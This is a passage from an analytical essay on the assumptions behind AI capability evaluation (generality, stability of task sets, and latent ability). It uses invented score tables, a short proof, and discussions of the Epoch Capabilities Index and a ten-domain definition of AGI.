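| Stability engineer's | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Generality engineer's | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The generality engineer wins because Dhar and colleagues give that engineer the full list of sports and withhold polo from the stability engineer. If the stability engineer's set $S$ contained all three sports and the rule $F$ averaged them with the weights in $Q$, $E_S$ would equal $E_G$ and the two engineers would build the same robot. If someone then added sumo wrestling, with an ideal weight of 1.5, that robot would score 0. The generality engineer would then have the same problem that the stability engineer had with polo.

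The realism engineer's difficulty is that no single ability helps in every sport. The lighter robot is better at badminton and the heavier one at polo, so neither can have more "athletic intelligence" than the other in that sense. There is still a finite $I(M)$, because the three scores themselves form one, and here a single number, the robot's weight, determines all three.

The conflict between sports also affects the generality engineer. A change in weight that improves the robot's polo makes its badminton worse, so minimising the average error produces a compromise. Dhar and colleagues call this a representation that "transfers flexibly across all tasks", but nothing in the set-up guarantees that a compromise will transfer to anything. The engineers are also building robots, whereas the premise is about evaluating them, and an evaluator could test every robot at all three sports.

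The second premise is still true in a modest sense, since calculating $E_G$ requires no theory of what produced the scores.

Oldenburg and the same two colleagues seem to disagree with this in their companion paper. They treat Legg and Hutter's weighted average over environments as a realist measure, because assigning weights implies that environments can be compared and combined. $E_G$ has the same form, so by that standard it is realist too.

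Scores can share a unit without sharing a cause, which resolves the conflict. Averaging requires 0.8 in translation to count as much as 0.8 in coding, before weighting, but the same property need not have produced both scores. The choice of unit can still decide which model ranks higher. Under equal weights, the invented model C has a higher average than model A, but if an evaluator counts a task as done only when a model scores at least 0.85, A completes two of the four tasks and C completes none.

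### Necessity and sufficiency

Dhar and colleagues argue for necessity on the grounds that an average hides how success changes with difficulty. Since $E_G$ is an average, their argument supports only their other measure of generality, the reciprocal of spread.

They add that accounting for the agent-characteristic curve keeps results stable when the mix of tasks changes. This holds if only the proportions of easy and hard tasks change, but not if the mix of subjects changes within a level of difficulty. Suppose arithmetic and coding items are equally hard. Model A's curve at that level is 0.55 if half the items are arithmetic, and 0.76 if four fifths are.

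Their reasons for excluding the other two assumptions are also weak. They say that fixing a set of tasks removes the difficulty structure, but researchers have plotted success against difficulty for fixed sets of mazes and letter series. They also say that a latent ability adds nothing to the observable success curve. But the curve requires a difficulty scale, and evaluators who take that scale from an item response model estimate an ability along with it.

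In one sense, evaluation by averages always involves generality, because $Q$ may put all its weight on a single task. A hospital that tests a system only on X-rays is calculating $E_G$ for a $Q$ restricted to X-rays. Read this way, the third premise is true of such evaluations but gives no reason to prefer broad systems to narrow ones. Dhar and colleagues separately argue that narrow systems are often brittle and hard to maintain when their uses change. The hospital could accept this and still decide that a narrow system suits it.

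Generality is enough for reporting how a model performs on average over a defined domain. Dhar and colleagues also say that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about "unseen but related tasks". Even with the error rate in their theorem corrected, "related" means drawn from the same $Q$, so an evaluator can give up a fixed set of tasks and still depend on a fixed domain. If 30% of the weight on every task moved to new kinds of work, C's average of 0.69 could end up anywhere between 0.48 and 0.78.

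Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a different problem for sufficiency. They too define general intelligence by success across many goals and environments, without a unified capacity behind it, but they argue that any way of reducing this breadth to one number is arbitrary. If one scoring method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about equally plausible method will give a very different figure. This is a serious objection to using $E_G$ for intelligence in general, but it matters much less to a translation office, which can take the weights from its own work.

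### Tables in which one assumption holds and another fails

Two assumptions are logically independent if either can be true when the other is false. Generality meets this test because it is a claim about what is worth measuring, and such a claim is consistent with any set of scores. Someone can believe that a single ability underlies performance but care only about how well a system reads X-rays, or can value breadth without believing in any such ability.

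Stability and latent ability are harder to separate. Dhar and colleagues suggest that latent ability leads to stability. In their account, if intelligence is a fixed property, the capacities it produces are fixed too, so a suitable set of tasks could represent them. To check this, we can call a task set stable if it ranks the models in the same order as the whole domain does, and say that a single ability fits the scores if more of it never lowers a score.

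The three invented models show that stability doesn't require a single ability. These are their averages under equal weights:

| Model | Arithmetic and coding | Arithmetic and translation | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

On arithmetic and coding together, the models rank as they do on the full list, with C first and the other two tied. Yet no single ability can explain the scores, because A beats C at arithmetic and loses to it at coding. Both assumptions fail in the second column, but an evaluator could still calculate the averages in the last column.

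A latent ability doesn't guarantee that a particular set is stable either:

| Model | Simple sums | Hard proofs |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A single mathematical ability, of which E has more, fits these scores perfectly. On a test of simple sums, the two models tie because both reach the ceiling, so that test can't measure the difference between them, even if the ability is real.

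If there is more than one ability, the choice of tasks can even reverse a ranking. Suppose arithmetic and translation depend on one ability, in which the order is A, C, B, while coding and planning depend on another, in which the order is C, B, A. This is consistent with all twelve scores in the original table. An evaluator who tests only arithmetic and translation measures only the first ability and ranks A first, so a fixed latent structure doesn't make every set of tasks representative.

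### When every task set gives the same ranking

The separation breaks down when both assumptions take their strongest form. Consider a finite list of models and tasks, with scores free of measurement error and combined by averaging. The following statements are then equivalent:

1. No two task sets put any pair of models in opposite orders.
2. Each model $M$ has a single number $\theta(M)$, and each task $t$ has a function $g_t$ that never decreases, such that $f_M(t) = g_t(\theta(M))$.

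The second statement implies the first. If $\theta(M)$ is at least as large as $\theta(N)$, model $M$ scores at least as high as $N$ on every task. Its average is then at least as high on every set, though some sets may give a tie, as the simple sums did.

For the other direction, suppose that no two sets reverse the order of a pair of models. A set may contain just one task, so if $M$ beat $N$ on one task and lost on another, each task would form a set, and the two sets would order the models differently. The first statement rules this out. So in every pair, one model does at least as well as the other on every task.

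Now let $\theta(M)$ be the model's plain average over all the tasks:

$$\theta(M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} f_M(t)$$

If $M$ has the higher average, it must be the model that does at least as well on every task. If the averages are equal, the scores must be equal on every task, since any advantage on one task would need a disadvantage on another to cancel it. Each task's score therefore depends only on $\theta$ and never falls as $\theta$ rises, which is the second statement.

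An evaluator therefore can't accept one of these strong assumptions and reject the other. The number that serves as the ability is $E_G$ with equal weights, so an evaluator who believes in a single ability would rank the models the same way as one who only averages scores. The proof shows that such a number exists, but not that it causes anything.

The result also shows that choosing $Q$ is hardest for those who, like Dhar and colleagues, reject a single ability. If one ability fits, every choice of $Q$ gives the same order apart from ties, so nobody has to defend the weights. Otherwise, the order of some pair of models depends on the weights.

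Real scores contain errors, so two closely matched models will sometimes swap places by chance. A looser version of the result allows for small reversals. If one model is never more than 2 points behind another on any task, no weighted average can put it more than 2 points behind. The equivalence also applies only to the models and tasks on the list. For example, B and C alone fit a single ability, but the set no longer does once A is added.

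The strong form is very unlikely to hold for current models. In *RSI Arena*, the human ratings had a correlation of −0.30 with one mathematics competition, so many pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. Noise may explain some of these reversals, but if both measures reflected a single ability, noise would have to explain all of them.

### Why evidence for one assumption depends on another

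Even when two assumptions are logically independent, an evaluator may have to rely on one to support the other. This becomes clear when someone asks about a task that nobody has tested.

Suppose an office wants to know how well A will summarise legal documents. If the four tested tasks are a random sample of the office's work, the natural forecast is A's average of 0.55. But A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks, so this forecast is almost useless for any particular task. An evaluator who accepts the two abilities described above would ask which one summarising depends on, and forecast about 0.9 or 0.2 accordingly. If the theory of two abilities is right, either forecast is much more informative than the average.

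The first method relies on sampling from a defined domain, and the second on a model of ability. Sampling fails if the tasks aren't a sample of that domain. Jo and Wilson point out that the same people or process usually word all of a benchmark's questions, so even the wordings aren't independent draws. A model of ability fails if the new task depends on something other than the ability it describes. An evaluator who rejects both methods can still report the scores, but has no basis for extending them to other tasks.

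Evidence for an ability depends in turn on which tasks the evaluator used. If one evaluator tested A, B and C only on arithmetic and translation, and another tested them only on coding and planning, each would find that a single ability fits the scores perfectly, but the first would rank A highest and the second would rank A lowest. Neither could discover the mistake without some of the other's tasks. An evaluator must therefore already have reason to think that the tasks represent the domain before trusting an estimated ability as general.

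The estimate also depends on which skills the evaluator assumes. Jo and Wilson used two skill structures to analyse the same answers from seven openly available models. In the first, poor results at recommending films could only mean weak social reasoning. The second added world knowledge as a separate skill, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Adding tasks that require world knowledge but not social reasoning would help to show which structure is better.

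Correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index call for similar caution. Epoch AI reports that the index's correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are expected, because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current version uses 59, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A high correlation between the index and ARC-AGI is therefore weaker evidence of a general ability than a high correlation between the index and a test it doesn't include would be.

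The dependence can help an evaluator. If two abilities lie behind the four invented tasks, a short test should include one task for each ability. All four such pairs rank A, B and C in the same order as the full list. Knowing the abilities then helps the evaluator choose a representative set, but the evaluator first needs results on all four tasks to identify those abilities.

### A definition of AGI with ten domains

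*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how the three assumptions combine in practice. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...", and divides this into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses. Evaluators score a system by adapting the kinds of test that psychologists give to people.

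The scores for two OpenAI models, both of which newer models have since overtaken, were:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
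| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in each of the ten domains, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead, but the gap depends on the weights. It is 30 points with equal weights, 70 if only reasoning counts, and zero if only memory storage, memory retrieval and speed count. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weightings could be reasonable.

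*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that taking the list of domains from an existing theory prevents anyone from quietly narrowing it after seeing what a system is good at. But people still decide how to adapt each test for machines and how much each domain should count, and the paper says they should disclose those choices.

Dhar and colleagues cite the definition as an attempt to identify a fixed set of tasks, which is only partly accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks in words and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time, so a saturated dataset can be replaced. The list of domains and the kinds of task within them stay fixed. This is less strict than keeping the same questions, but the list still has to represent what a well-educated adult can do. It leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch, and its examples are specific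 to English.

The definition makes a stronger assumption about latent abilities, because it requires tests to measure the same abilities in machines as in people (measurement invariance). Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way this can fail. Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by letting it read a very long text at once, so a strong working memory can be mistaken for long-term memory. The ten domains also describe how people differ from one another, and AI models need not differ in the same ways.

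Adding up the domain scores creates another problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited because it can't store new memories. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with a simple sum. But a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide every improvement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting the whole profile of scores, which avoids both problems.

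### What four kinds of evaluation assume

None of the evaluations in this table avoids all three assumptions, although each relies on them to a different extent:

| Evaluation | Breadth and weights | What has to stay fixed | Latent ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed leaderboard | Someone chooses the benchmarks and their weights, often equal ones | The tasks and the scoring rule, which must go on representing the domain | None, if readers treat the score as an average |
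| Linked index, such as Epoch AI's | The statistical fit gives more influence to benchmarks that separate models sharply | No particular tasks, but enough models must take both old and new tests | One ability that predicts results on every benchmark |
| Demand profiles | Broad coverage, with no overall weights until a user specifies a mix of tasks | The 18 rating scales and the way raters apply them | Eighteen abilities, which the scales define in advance |
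| Ten-domain definition of AGI | Ten domains at 10% each | The domains and kinds of task, though the tests can change | Abilities found in people, which the tests must also measure in machines |
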